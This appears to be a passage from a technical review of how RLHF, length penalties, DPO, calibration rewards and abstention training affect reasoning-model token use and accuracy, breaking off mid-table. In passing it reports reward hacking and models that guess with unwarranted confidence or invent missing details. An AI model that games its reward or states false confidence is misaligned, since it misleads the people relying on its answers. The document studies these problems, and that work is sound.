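Unfinished responses can dominate this comparison. Suppose three finished answers score 3.5, three others score 4.5, and two unfinished responses score −6. GRPO's scaling gives the finished answers about +0.46 and +0.69, and the unfinished ones about −1.72. The model therefore learns far more from whether a response finishes than from how good a finished answer is.

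The limit thus acts as a length penalty here too. Some developers exclude responses that hit the limit from training, a practice called overlong filtering, but Wang and colleagues included them during RLHF to encourage shorter responses.

The limit directly affects only traces approaching 12,000 tokens, so it doesn't fully explain the savings on easy problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the shorter reasoning to less verbosity and repetition. Repetitive traces are probably the most likely to hit the limit, and a model that learns to avoid loops on chat prompts may also avoid them on programming problems.

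Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from models finishing more of their attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, small and medium-sized models of this kind failed to finish 15–20% of AIME attempts within 32,000 tokens. The final tests allowed 64,000, which would have reduced these failures but perhaps not eliminated them.

### Mathematics and programming made the reasoning longer again

The savings from RLHF did not last through the rest of training. The following table shows how the unified 8B model's reasoning tokens on LiveCodeBench v6 changed across training stages.

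| Stage | Response limit in training | Change in reasoning tokens | LiveCodeBench v6 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 32,000 | Starting point | 56.7% | 72.8% |
| RLHF | 12,000 | Sharp fall | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Instruction following | 8,000 | Further fall of 20% | 66.7% | 75.2% |
| Mathematics | 24,000, then 32,000 and 40,000 | Rise | 67.4% | 81.9% |
| Programming | 44,000–48,000 | Substantial rise | 71.5% | 80.5% |

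Reasoning became shorter early in the mathematics stage. At first, 30–50% of responses to the training problems were unfinished when they reached the 24,000-token limit. This fell to around 15% after about 100 steps, even though the team ignored overlong responses in this stage instead of scoring them as failures. The reward depended on correctness, so the shorter reasoning did not come from human preferences.

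The team then raised the limit to 32,000 and later 40,000 tokens so that the model could reason for longer. The last increase raised accuracy on the hardest AIME problems from 30% to 40%, while accuracy on the rest stayed high, so some of the additional tokens were useful. The finished model's token count reflects all these stages, so we can't tell from it alone how many tokens RLHF saved.

### Longer reasoning in Nemotron 3 Nano

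*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters, about a tenth of which are active for each token. NVIDIA ran correctness-reward training both before and after RLHF.

The reward model for RLHF is a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters. It receives two responses to the same prompt, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also rates which response is better, to break ties. Nano generates 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16. A response's base reward is its average score from its two comparisons. NVIDIA released a later reward model of this kind with *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

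With the base reward alone, responses grew rapidly during RLHF. NVIDIA doesn't regard this as reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward, because most of the growth was in the reasoning trace and the reward model judged only the final answer. It compares the growth to that of DeepSeek-R1, which learned to use more compute to earn better rewards. But most RLHF prompts don't need extensive reasoning, and NVIDIA wanted to remove thinking it considered redundant.

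It did so with a bonus that depends on how long a trace is compared with the others for the same prompt:

w = 1 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

Here ℓ is the length of the trace, and ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest traces in the group. The shortest gets 1 and the longest gets 0. NVIDIA subtracts the group's average, w̄, so that the adjustments add up to zero, and does the same for the length of the final answer. The reward becomes

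R = base reward + 0.5 · (w − w̄) for the trace + 0.5 · (w − w̄) for the answer

The response with the shortest trace gets another 0.5 if its base reward reaches the 80th percentile of the group. The response with the shortest answer gets 0.5 under the same condition.

Suppose a group has four responses, and consider only the length of their traces.

| Trace length | Base reward | Length adjustment | Adjusted reward |
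|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 3.8 | +0.22 | 4.02 |
| 2,000 tokens | 4.0 | +0.09 | 4.09 |
| 3,000 tokens | 4.2 | −0.03 | 4.17 |
| 5,000 tokens | 4.3 | −0.28 | 4.02 |

The average reward is about 4.08 both before and after the adjustment. The 5,000-token response has the best answer, but its adjusted reward is below average, so training makes it less likely. The shortest trace gets no extra bonus because its answer has the lowest score.

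NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. The figure does not separate reasoning from answers, and the brevity bonus applies to both. The bonus caused this reduction, since the preference reward had been increasing length.

### What could explain the opposite results

The two RLHF recipes differ in several ways at once.

| | Nemotron-Cascade | Nemotron 3 Nano |
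|---|---|---|
| Training before RLHF | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning, then correctness-reward training |
| Reward model | 72 billion parameters, scores each answer separately | 235 billion parameters, reasons about two answers at a time |
| Response limit | 12,000 tokens | 49,000 tokens in correctness-reward training |
| Reasoning length without a bonus | Fell sharply | Rose rapidly |

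The length limit is probably the most important difference. Few chat prompts would lead a model to write 49,000 tokens, so a limit that high would put little pressure on response length, whereas a rambling trace could exceed 12,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B's shorter responses after plain GRPO with a tight limit fit this explanation.

The reward model could also influence response length. Wang and colleagues tested this by training AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model, AceReason earned higher rewards by writing longer outputs. Its Arena-Hard score was much lower when adjusted for style, which suggests that much of the unadjusted score came from length. With the largest reward model, response length was far more stable and accuracy on AIME 2025 was about three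 percentage points higher. Programming scores differed by less than one point across reward models.

A weak reward model can therefore make RLHF less efficient, but this probably doesn't explain Nano's extra text. Nano's reward model was larger than any of these, and most of the extra text was in traces that the reward model never received.

The comparison also suggests that the starting model matters. Wang and colleagues used the same basic recipe for AceReason and Nemotron-Cascade. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, AceReason's responses stayed at a fairly stable length, while Nemotron-Cascade's reasoning became much shorter. Nemotron-Cascade came straight from supervised fine-tuning and had more excess text to remove. RLHF may therefore save many more tokens in a verbose model than in one that earlier reinforcement learning has already made more concise. Nano had also been through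 correctness-reward training before RLHF.

How GRPO averages updates also affects response length. Nemotron-Cascade's version gives every token in a batch equal weight, so longer responses count for more. When RLHF showed signs of collapse, switching to equal weight for each response helped suppress large increases in length. With the smallest reward model, this change extended stable training from 350 steps to 550.

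Neither experiment isolates the effect of human preferences. One test would be to repeat Nemotron-Cascade's RLHF from the same starting model, with the same prompts and the same 12,000-token limit, but give every finished answer the same score. The model would learn only to finish in time. If its reasoning became as short as in the original run, the limit would explain the reduction, but if it stayed longer, the difference would be due to the preferences. For Nano, the equivalent test would use the length bonus without the preference reward.

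### Preference rewards with and without length control

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair test in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. They trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts about writing, decisions and following instructions. Within each comparison, all runs used the same prompts, reward model and number of steps, and differed only in length control. One run used the reward model's scores alone. Others added NVIDIA's bonus, the multiplicative penalty GR³, or the team's own method, QGLAS. The scores below are averages over an instruction-following test and two parts of Arena-Hard, and the token counts include reasoning and answers.

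| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Average tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Reward model's scores alone | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| With NVIDIA's bonus | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| With GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| With QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

The preference reward alone increased total tokens by 11% for Qwen3-4B and 10% for GLM-4.7-Flash. The judge also scored the answers much higher, so the extra tokens may have been worthwhile. But those gains were in chat and creative writing. On the instruction-following test, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 29.2 to 26.9 and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 53.0 to 40.1. If responses on that test grew as they did on average, both models also used more tokens per correct answer. Nemotron-Cascade's IFEval score similarly fell after RLHF.

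NVIDIA's brevity bonus cut total tokens by about 32% compared with the reward model's scores alone, but kept only 75% of the quality gain for Qwen3-4B and 68% for GLM-4.7-Flash. This doesn't necessarily contradict NVIDIA's claim that accuracy held up, because a brevity bonus may leave answers to math problems unchanged but remove detail that a judge values in a story or advice. The models and reward models also differed.

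Weng and colleagues trace the loss to the problem in the four-response example, where a length adjustment turns an above-average response into a below-average one. Even a small adjustment can do this because reward model scores are often close together. When the team applied GR³ to stored groups of responses, 11.7% of the responses switched between encouraged and discouraged, compared with 0.3% after the team converted the same scores to pass or fail. Length penalties that work well for mathematics may therefore need changes before developers use them with preference rewards.

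QGLAS computes each response's advantage from quality alone and only then considers length:

A + λh

A is the ordinary GRPO-style advantage, which is positive for responses of above-average quality. The term h is positive for above-average responses that are shorter than the mean length of the above-average responses, and zero for all others. λ sets the strength of this bonus and is larger when the above-average responses have similar scores. In the four-response example, the 3,000-token and 5,000-token responses are above average, and their mean length is 4,000 tokens, so the 3,000-token response gets a bonus and the 5,000-token response keeps its original positive advantage.

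With QGLAS, both models used a quarter fewer tokens than before any of this training and kept nearly all of the quality gain. A developer can therefore get better-liked answers with less inference compute. But the reduction comes from the length control, since the same preference reward without it increased token use.

### DPO on whole reasoning traces

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo 3 Think, an open reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, with DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each pair had a preferred response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about one fiftieth the size. Both models had thinking on. No person or judge model compared the responses, so the pairs reflect differences in ability more than human taste.

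DPO raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 57.6% to 62.7%, and on LiveCodeBench v3 from 67.8% to 75.1%. On the easier MATH test, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.4%. The gains seem to have required the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. When the team trained an intermediate version to imitate only the preferred responses, its average score dropped from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO raised it to 72.9.

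Ettinger and colleagues report that responses became slightly shorter at the start of the reinforcement learning that followed, then slowly grew. The average was 14,628 tokens in a run with a limit of 32,000. About a fifth of the prompts in this stage were general chat prompts scored by a judge model, and the rest had automatic checks of mathematics, code or instructions, so the growth can't be attributed to preferences or correctness alone. These figures also don't show whether DPO had already lengthened the traces. If it had, the higher accuracy may have come with more tokens.

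### Removing the length bias before DPO

Olmo 3 Instruct, a sister model, answers without a separate thinking phase, although it can still write out its working on mathematics problems. Its preference data strongly favoured longer responses. In a fifth of the pairs labelled by a GPT judge, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in a fifth of the pairs that matched a large model's response with a small model's, it was at least 564 tokens longer. To limit this bias, the team removed chat and multi-turn pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens.

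Length control substantially shortened the model's responses but lowered its scores on tests where longer reasoning helps, such as MATH and AIME. The team accepted the lower scores because, in informal trials, they almost always preferred the shorter, more direct model.

After reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model performed better overall, reversing the earlier result. Its scores also improved more steadily on most tests, while runs from a higher-scoring DPO model without length control showed earlier signs of instability. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that, for the 7B model, this is because reinforcement learning limited responses to 8,000 tokens. A model that needs 7,000 tokens for a typical solution has little room for longer ones, while a model that needs 4,000 can double the length of its solutions.

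This is evidence that preference training can prepare a model to use tokens more efficiently in a later stage. The benefit came from removing the length bias in the preference data and may depend on the limit. Olmo 3 Think was trained with a limit four times as high, which might make a concise starting point matter less.

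## Training for calibrated confidence

Calibration training teaches a model to state a confidence that matches how often it is right. It doesn't directly shorten responses, but it can save tokens by making confidence a more reliable signal for when to stop reasoning early (early exit). In the main experiment with RLCR, a calibration method, responses were almost three times as long as after ordinary correctness-reward training, mostly because the model also wrote an analysis of its doubts. There is little direct evidence of savings. One experiment trained for calibration and then found that early exit used fewer tokens at similar accuracy, though on a single test. Another trained models to predict their own confidence, which shortened reasoning by 10–19% whether or not that confidence was accurate.

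### Why correctness rewards encourage confident guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing the answer to a question. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours the guess. The reward also doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so the model can claim to be 99% sure of every answer without losing any reward.

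In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured calibration using expected calibration error. They sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by its size. After training with a correctness reward on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, their model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had claimed certainty in every answer.

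Training that rewards correct answers can improve or worsen calibration, depending on the test. On HotpotQA itself, calibration error fell from 0.53 because accuracy rose towards the model's high confidence. On six other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this kind of training made models more overconfident on mathematics.

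Earlier work found that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated and that RLHF makes them less so, even when it improves accuracy. Recent work, including *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), still supports this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes two proposed causes: reward models tend to score confident answers higher whether or not they are right, and preference training can concentrate a model's probability on one of several plausible answers.

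### The RLCR reward

RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A wrong answer at 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong answer at 0.2 earns only −0.04.

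If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of success, p, so stating that chance gives the highest expected reward. The first term grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If the model has a 70% chance of success, its average reward is 0.49 when it states 0.7 and 0.45 when it states 0.9.

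Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules also work if they are bounded. The logarithmic score, which penalises a confident mistake without limit, can fail. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under both the logarithmic score and RLCR. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns, on average, about −0.19 under the logarithmic score and 0.25 under RLCR.

RLCR's reward does not favor brevity, and it can encourage more checking than a reward for correctness alone. A check that raises the chance of success from 90% to 95% adds 0.05 to the ordinary reward but 0.0925 to RLCR's. RLCR even rewards checks that leave the answer unchanged. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and a check can settle whether it is, the average RLCR reward rises from 0.25 to 0.5, because the model can then state a confidence of 1 or 0 instead of 0.5. The ordinary reward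 stays the same. The incentive is weaker when the answer is unlikely to be right, since going from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to RLCR's reward. A model trained with both RLCR and a length penalty might therefore give up sooner on problems it is unlikely to solve and spend longer on promising ones.

### Accuracy, calibration and tokens

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not learned to write long reasoning traces, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing. It wrote its reasoning, then an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its level of confidence. They also tested each trained model with and without the analysis. Tokens per correct answer are calculated from the other figures.

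| Training and output | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Average tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 | about 146 |
| Correctness reward, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 | about 360 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 | about 183 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 | about 401 |

RLCR cut calibration error to less than a tenth of its former level and lost about one point of accuracy, but it used 2.7 times as many tokens per correct answer. Most of the extra text is the analysis. Without it, RLCR still had a calibration error of only 0.09 and used 21 more tokens than the model trained for correctness, including those that state its confidence. On the six other tests, RLCR with its analysis averaged 300 tokens, compared with 142 for the correctness reward. It was also slightly more accurate (56.2%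 versus 53.9%), but not by enough to make up for the extra length.

The relative increase in tokens would be much smaller for a model that reasons at length. The analysis adds about 136 tokens on HotpotQA, which would lengthen a 10,000-token response by about 1.4%. But these experiments limited responses to 1,536 tokens on HotpotQA and 4,096 on mathematics, so they can't show whether RLCR would lengthen or shorten a long reasoning trace.

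On mathematics, RLCR was about as accurate as training with the correctness reward alone (72.7% and 72.9%), and it lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier, trained to judge the ordinary model's answers, was equally well calibrated. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model that has to process every response, and the count of generated tokens doesn't include that compute.

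### Why RLCR's confidence scores can be hard to use

Later researchers found that stated confidence tends to cluster on a few numbers. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), right and wrong answers often get the same numbers even after training with RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the problem to how the model states confidence before reinforcement learning. If a model almost never gives 40% as its confidence, training rarely has a chance to reward that answer. The paper proposes first fine-tuning the model on a wider range of confidence values, based partly on how often it solves each question. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

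RLCR may also reduce accuracy more in practice than its theorem suggests. The theorem identifies which answer and confidence earn the most reward, but does not guarantee that training will find them. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the weight of the Brier term mostly traded accuracy against calibration. On five mathematics tests, the paper's RLCR version of DeepSeek's 7B distilled model was 61.0% accurate with a calibration error of 0.189, while the plain GRPO version was 62.1% accurate with an error of 0.130.

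That comparison partly reflects how they measured confidence, because the RLCR model stated its confidence in words, while a probe estimated the GRPO model's. Wang and colleagues also attribute all of the RLCR model's calibration error to overconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with their chart showing that its average confidence was only 0.23, far below its accuracy on these tests.

### How better calibration could make early exit cheaper

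Suppose a model needs 8,000 tokens to finish each of 100 problems and gets 92 right. An operator stops the reasoning when the model's confidence reaches 0.9, which happens after 4,000 tokens on every problem. A calibrated model then gets 90 right, while an overconfident one gets 70. To get 90 right answers from the overconfident model, the operator has to raise the threshold to 0.98, which the model reaches after 7,000 tokens.

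| Stopping point | Right answers | Total tokens | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 92 | 800,000 | about 8,700 |
| Calibrated model, 0.9 | 90 | 400,000 | about 4,400 |
| Overconfident model, 0.9 | 70 | 400,000 | about 5,700 |
| Overconfident model, 0.98 | 90 | 700,000 | about 7,800 |

At equal accuracy, the calibrated model saves 50% of the tokens and the overconfident one 12.5%. This result depends on when the overconfident model reaches 0.98. If it reached it after 4,000 tokens, the operator could use the higher threshold and save as much as with the calibrated model. Operators can also calibrate the stopping rule without retraining the model, as Akgül and colleagues did with LYNX.

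Low calibration error is also not enough for early exit, which needs confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which problems need more work. RLCR improves the separation. On HotpotQA, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 69% of comparisons, while the correctness-trained model's confidence did no better than chance. But RLCR trains only the confidence stated at the end, and early exit needs it partway through the reasoning.

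Calibration training would be most useful if it made one threshold work on new tasks, since Dong and colleagues found that thresholds often fail when the task changes. On unfamiliar tests, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, which was less than half that of the correctness-trained model but still large. With an error that large, answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 could easily be right only 70% of the time.

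Calibrated confidence can also save compute by indicating when a smaller model's answer is good enough. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trains a small model with a reward that falls as the model's stated confidence gets further from its success rate on the question.

### Does longer reasoning cause overconfidence?

A confidence threshold becomes less reliable if confidence rises only because the model has written more. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose that a model commits to an early hypothesis and then writes text that supports it, so its confidence grows even if the hypothesis is wrong. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, using prompts that ranged from asking for a direct answer to asking for a thorough exploration with checks.

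Their results give little support to the idea. The gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 49 points without reasoning to about 25 with the most reasoning, as accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. Only 42% of all responses in the experiment were usable, and uncertain responses may have been the most likely to be unusable. The reported calibration errors, between 0.015 and 0.104, can't be right if they describe the same responses, because calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

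Two earlier papers have stronger evidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts were in statements about climate science. It overstated their confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 thinking tokens. But a model could misjudge experts' confidence and still judge its own answers well. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines models' confidence in their own answers. Deeper reasoning raised accuracy overall, but confidence kept rising as accuracy levelled off, including on questions the models still got wrong.

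If this pattern is common, a model stuck on a hard problem may eventually become confident enough in a wrong answer to pass any fixed threshold. The operator would then need to raise the threshold as the reasoning gets longer, or disregard the model's confidence beyond a set length.

### Token confidence and the length of the trace

Some methods use the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens instead of its stated confidence. DeepConf averages these probabilities over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores a trace by its least confident window. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this score on DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, with 16 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows how often each score ranked a right attempt above a wrong one at the same problem, where chance is 50%.

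| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's least confident window | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| Shorter trace ranked higher | 71.5% | 63.6% |
| DeepConf after removing the effect of length | 48.6% | 52.0% |

Length predicted correctness at least as well as DeepConf, and once Mallappa controlled for length, the confidence score was no better than chance. The reason is partly statistical, because token confidence drifts slowly and a longer trace therefore has more chances to include a low-confidence stretch, even if its reasoning is just as good. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens within each long MATH-500 trace to destroy this drift, about four fifths of the effect disappeared.

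DeepConf is meant to save tokens when a model answers a problem many times and takes a majority vote. With half the tokens of the full vote on MATH-500, stopping low-confidence attempts gave at most 88.4% accuracy, while making fewer attempts gave 90.0%. On GSM8K the methods were nearly equal. These results come from one small model, and only 31 MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong attempts to compare. They also don't apply directly to DEER, which measures confidence in a trial answer instead of across the whole reasoning trace.

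*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) also reports that length is a strong signal of correctness for eight models on MATH-500, but a much weaker one on unfamiliar material. A confidence method should therefore beat a simple rule based on length before its savings count as a benefit of calibration.

### Experiments that measured the savings

Wang and colleagues trained for better confidence and then compared token use at similar accuracy. Their method, RLCM, works on confidence during the reasoning. It cuts each training trace at several points, forces four answers at each, and uses a probe to estimate the model's confidence there. The reward for a correct final answer gains a bonus, equal to a tenth of this difference:

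average confidence where at least half the forced answers are right − average confidence where fewer are right

On the same five mathematics tests, RLCM had an accuracy of 61.8% and a calibration error of 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for GRPO. The team then applied early exit to AMC problems, stopping a trace when confidence was high enough to trust the answer or stayed so low that success was unlikely. RLCM used substantially fewer tokens than GRPO at comparable target accuracies.

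The saving may come partly from how the probe was trained. RLCM's probe was trained alongside the model throughout, while GRPO's was trained afterwards on attempts at only 80 problems. Training a new probe in the same way on each finished model would show how much the model itself had improved. The result also comes from a single mathematics test. Because it depends on an external stopping rule, it does not show that calibrated models reason less on their own.

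Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, did find shorter reasoning without a stopping rule. They began by observing that a Nemotron model typically wrote another 1,766 tokens after its confidence in a trial answer first reached 95%, although further reasoning at high confidence brought little average gain in accuracy.

Their training method, ConfSFT, interrupts a model's own traces at the word "Wait" and measures its confidence in a trial answer, as DEER does. It then trains the model to state that confidence as a percentage. The loss covers only the percentage, so the model isn't trained to imitate shorter traces. After training, the model reasons as usual and doesn't mention confidence. The team trained on competition mathematics and tested on mathematics, science and programming.

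| Model | Average accuracy, before and after | Average token saving | Range across five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% and 65.2% | 11.1% | 5–15% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% and 60.1% | 10.3% | 2–18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% and 69.5% | 19.2% | 13–25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4% and 70.8% | 11.1% | 7–17% |

Average accuracy barely changed, but two models did worse at programming. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B lost 1.9 points and GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.9, both more than the margin of error. In the same experiment, Arora and Zanette's length penalty saved only 5.5% on Nemotron and 1.8% on Gemma. Other brevity methods, such as GR³, have saved far more.

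ConfSFT is the clearest evidence that training on confidence can shorten reasoning, because its objective has no term for length. But its confidence targets come from the model's own probabilities, which Hosseini and colleagues do not treat as calibrated. If a model is 95% confident in a wrong answer, ConfSFT trains it to output a confidence of about 95%.

A separate comparison weakens the case that calibration caused the saving. The team replaced the confidence targets with 100% for a right trial answer and 2% for a wrong one, which tied the model's stated confidence to correctness. With these targets, Gemma's responses became 5.9% longer and Nemotron's 2.9% shorter, whereas the original targets shortened them by 11.7% and 9.7%. Randomly shuffled confidence targets saved no tokens on either model, so it mattered that each target matched its point in the reasoning. Learning to recognise their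 own confidence saved these two models more tokens than learning whether their answers were right.

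## Training models to admit what they cannot answer or did wrong

Reasoning models often spend more tokens on questions that have no answer than on questions they can solve, so stopping sooner on the unanswerable ones would save compute. Steering models towards abstention while they reason has cut their tokens on unanswerable mathematics problems by 31–54%. Training has had weaker results. Rewarding small models for correct answers and justified abstentions, but not for brevity, shortened their reasoning on unanswerable questions by only 7%. Training that also rewarded early stopping saved more. Confessions, another kind of honesty training, use more tokens because they add a report after the answer.

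### Long reasoning about questions with no answer

Some problems can't be answered because they leave out a necessary detail, such as one that asks for the value of 1 ⊗ 2 without defining ⊗. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave problems like this to five open reasoning models and told them to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models sometimes did, but at other times they invented the missing detail, such as a handling charge, and calculated an answer from it. Often they tried one interpretation after another until they ran out of tokens, which Liu and colleagues call cognitive fixation. On SUM, a set of altered competition problems, this happened to DeepSeek's 7B distilled model on 54% of the unanswerable problems and to Qwen3-8B on 36%.

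The DeepSeek model used more tokens on unanswerable problems than on solvable ones, averaging 4,878 versus 3,169 on SUM and 1,935 versus 597 on UMWP, a set of easier word problems. Qwen3-14B, however, used about 3,700 tokens on both kinds of SUM problem.

People don't seem to have this difficulty. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found no clear difference in how long 83 people took on answerable and unanswerable questions. Reasoning models wrote traces at least as long for the unanswerable questions as for the answerable ones, even though their prompt told them to stop as soon as they found that information was missing. Versions of the same models without reasoning training wrote about the same amount for both.

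The reasoning models first mentioned missing information within roughly the first quarter of their traces. After raising the possibility that something is missing, a model may reasonably check whether it can work out the detail, so the rest of the trace is not necessarily wasted.

Liu and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that models recognise unanswerable questions. They interrupted failed attempts and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases of cognitive fixation, the model said "I don't know" at least once. The models could also usually explain why a question was unanswerable when asked, but that request told them it was unanswerable. By the end of the reasoning, a probe of the models' internal activity distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones with more than 80% accuracy in most models. It was less accurate earlier, so recognition seems to build gradually.

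### Facts the model never learned

A question can also have an answer that the model doesn't know. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking about each fact eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. The study counted a fact as known to a model if at least 75% of the model's answers about it were right, and as unknown if fewer than 25% were.

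On the Arabic questions, Gemma-4-12B averaged 561 reasoning tokens for known facts and 1,062 for unknown ones, while GPT-OSS-120B averaged 210 and 412. Qwen3.6-35B reasoned about equally long for both. At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens on unknown facts preceded a wrong answer, although much of that follows from how unknown facts are defined.

The models retrieved a few more facts with reasoning. Gemma retrieved 9.0% of the Arabic facts with reasoning on, up from 6.5% with it off. GPT-OSS retrieved 16.1% at high effort, up from 11.5% at low effort, but used almost 20 times as many tokens (1,420 compared with 73).

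A system could try to detect that a model doesn't know an answer before it starts reasoning. In three of the models, a probe applied just before the answer ranked a known fact above an unknown one in 89–95% of comparisons. Aijaz and colleagues also simulated a gate for Gemma, in which the model answers once without thinking, then thinks only if that answer is right. This cut reasoning tokens per correct answer from 8,455 to 828, but accuracy fell from 11.9% to 6.8%. A real gate would do worse, because it would have to estimate whether the first answer was right, while the simulated one checked it against the answer key.

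Reasoning models sometimes give long, wrong responses to questions they can answer. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 50 wrong responses from each of three reasoning models by hand. In 24 to 29 of each model's responses, the model reasoned at length without reaching a conclusion and then guessed. In another 14 to 19, it found the right answer but then abandoned it. Admitting ignorance would help with the inconclusive attempts, but in the other cases the model should give the answer it has already found.

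### How reasoning training weakened abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a test with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises, treat matters of opinion as fact, or concern events after the model's training.

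The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Their traces often contained expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite.

More reasoning didn't consistently improve abstention. When the team raised the token budget of one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096, its accuracy on solvable questions improved, but its abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

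Checkpoints from each training stage of another model, Tülu 3, help identify the cause. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training with DPO improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question. The next stage, which rewarded correct answers, partly reversed this improvement, as one would expect when "I don't know" earns no reward.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, but later tests had similar results. Tsvilodub and colleagues included newer models, such as Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, and found that reasoning versions had a larger gap between answering and abstaining than ordinary versions. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 9% of the unanswerable questions in one test, compared with 31% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model from the same company.

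### Steering a model towards abstention

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that works at inference time, without changing the model's weights. At the end of each stretch of reasoning, their probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the software inserts an instruction that forbids unstated assumptions and tells the model to say "I don't know" if anything necessary is missing. An early-exit rule then limits how much longer the model reasons. The table gives results on SUM before and after the intervention.

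| Model | Abstention on unanswerable problems | Tokens on unanswerable problems | Tokens on answerable problems | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
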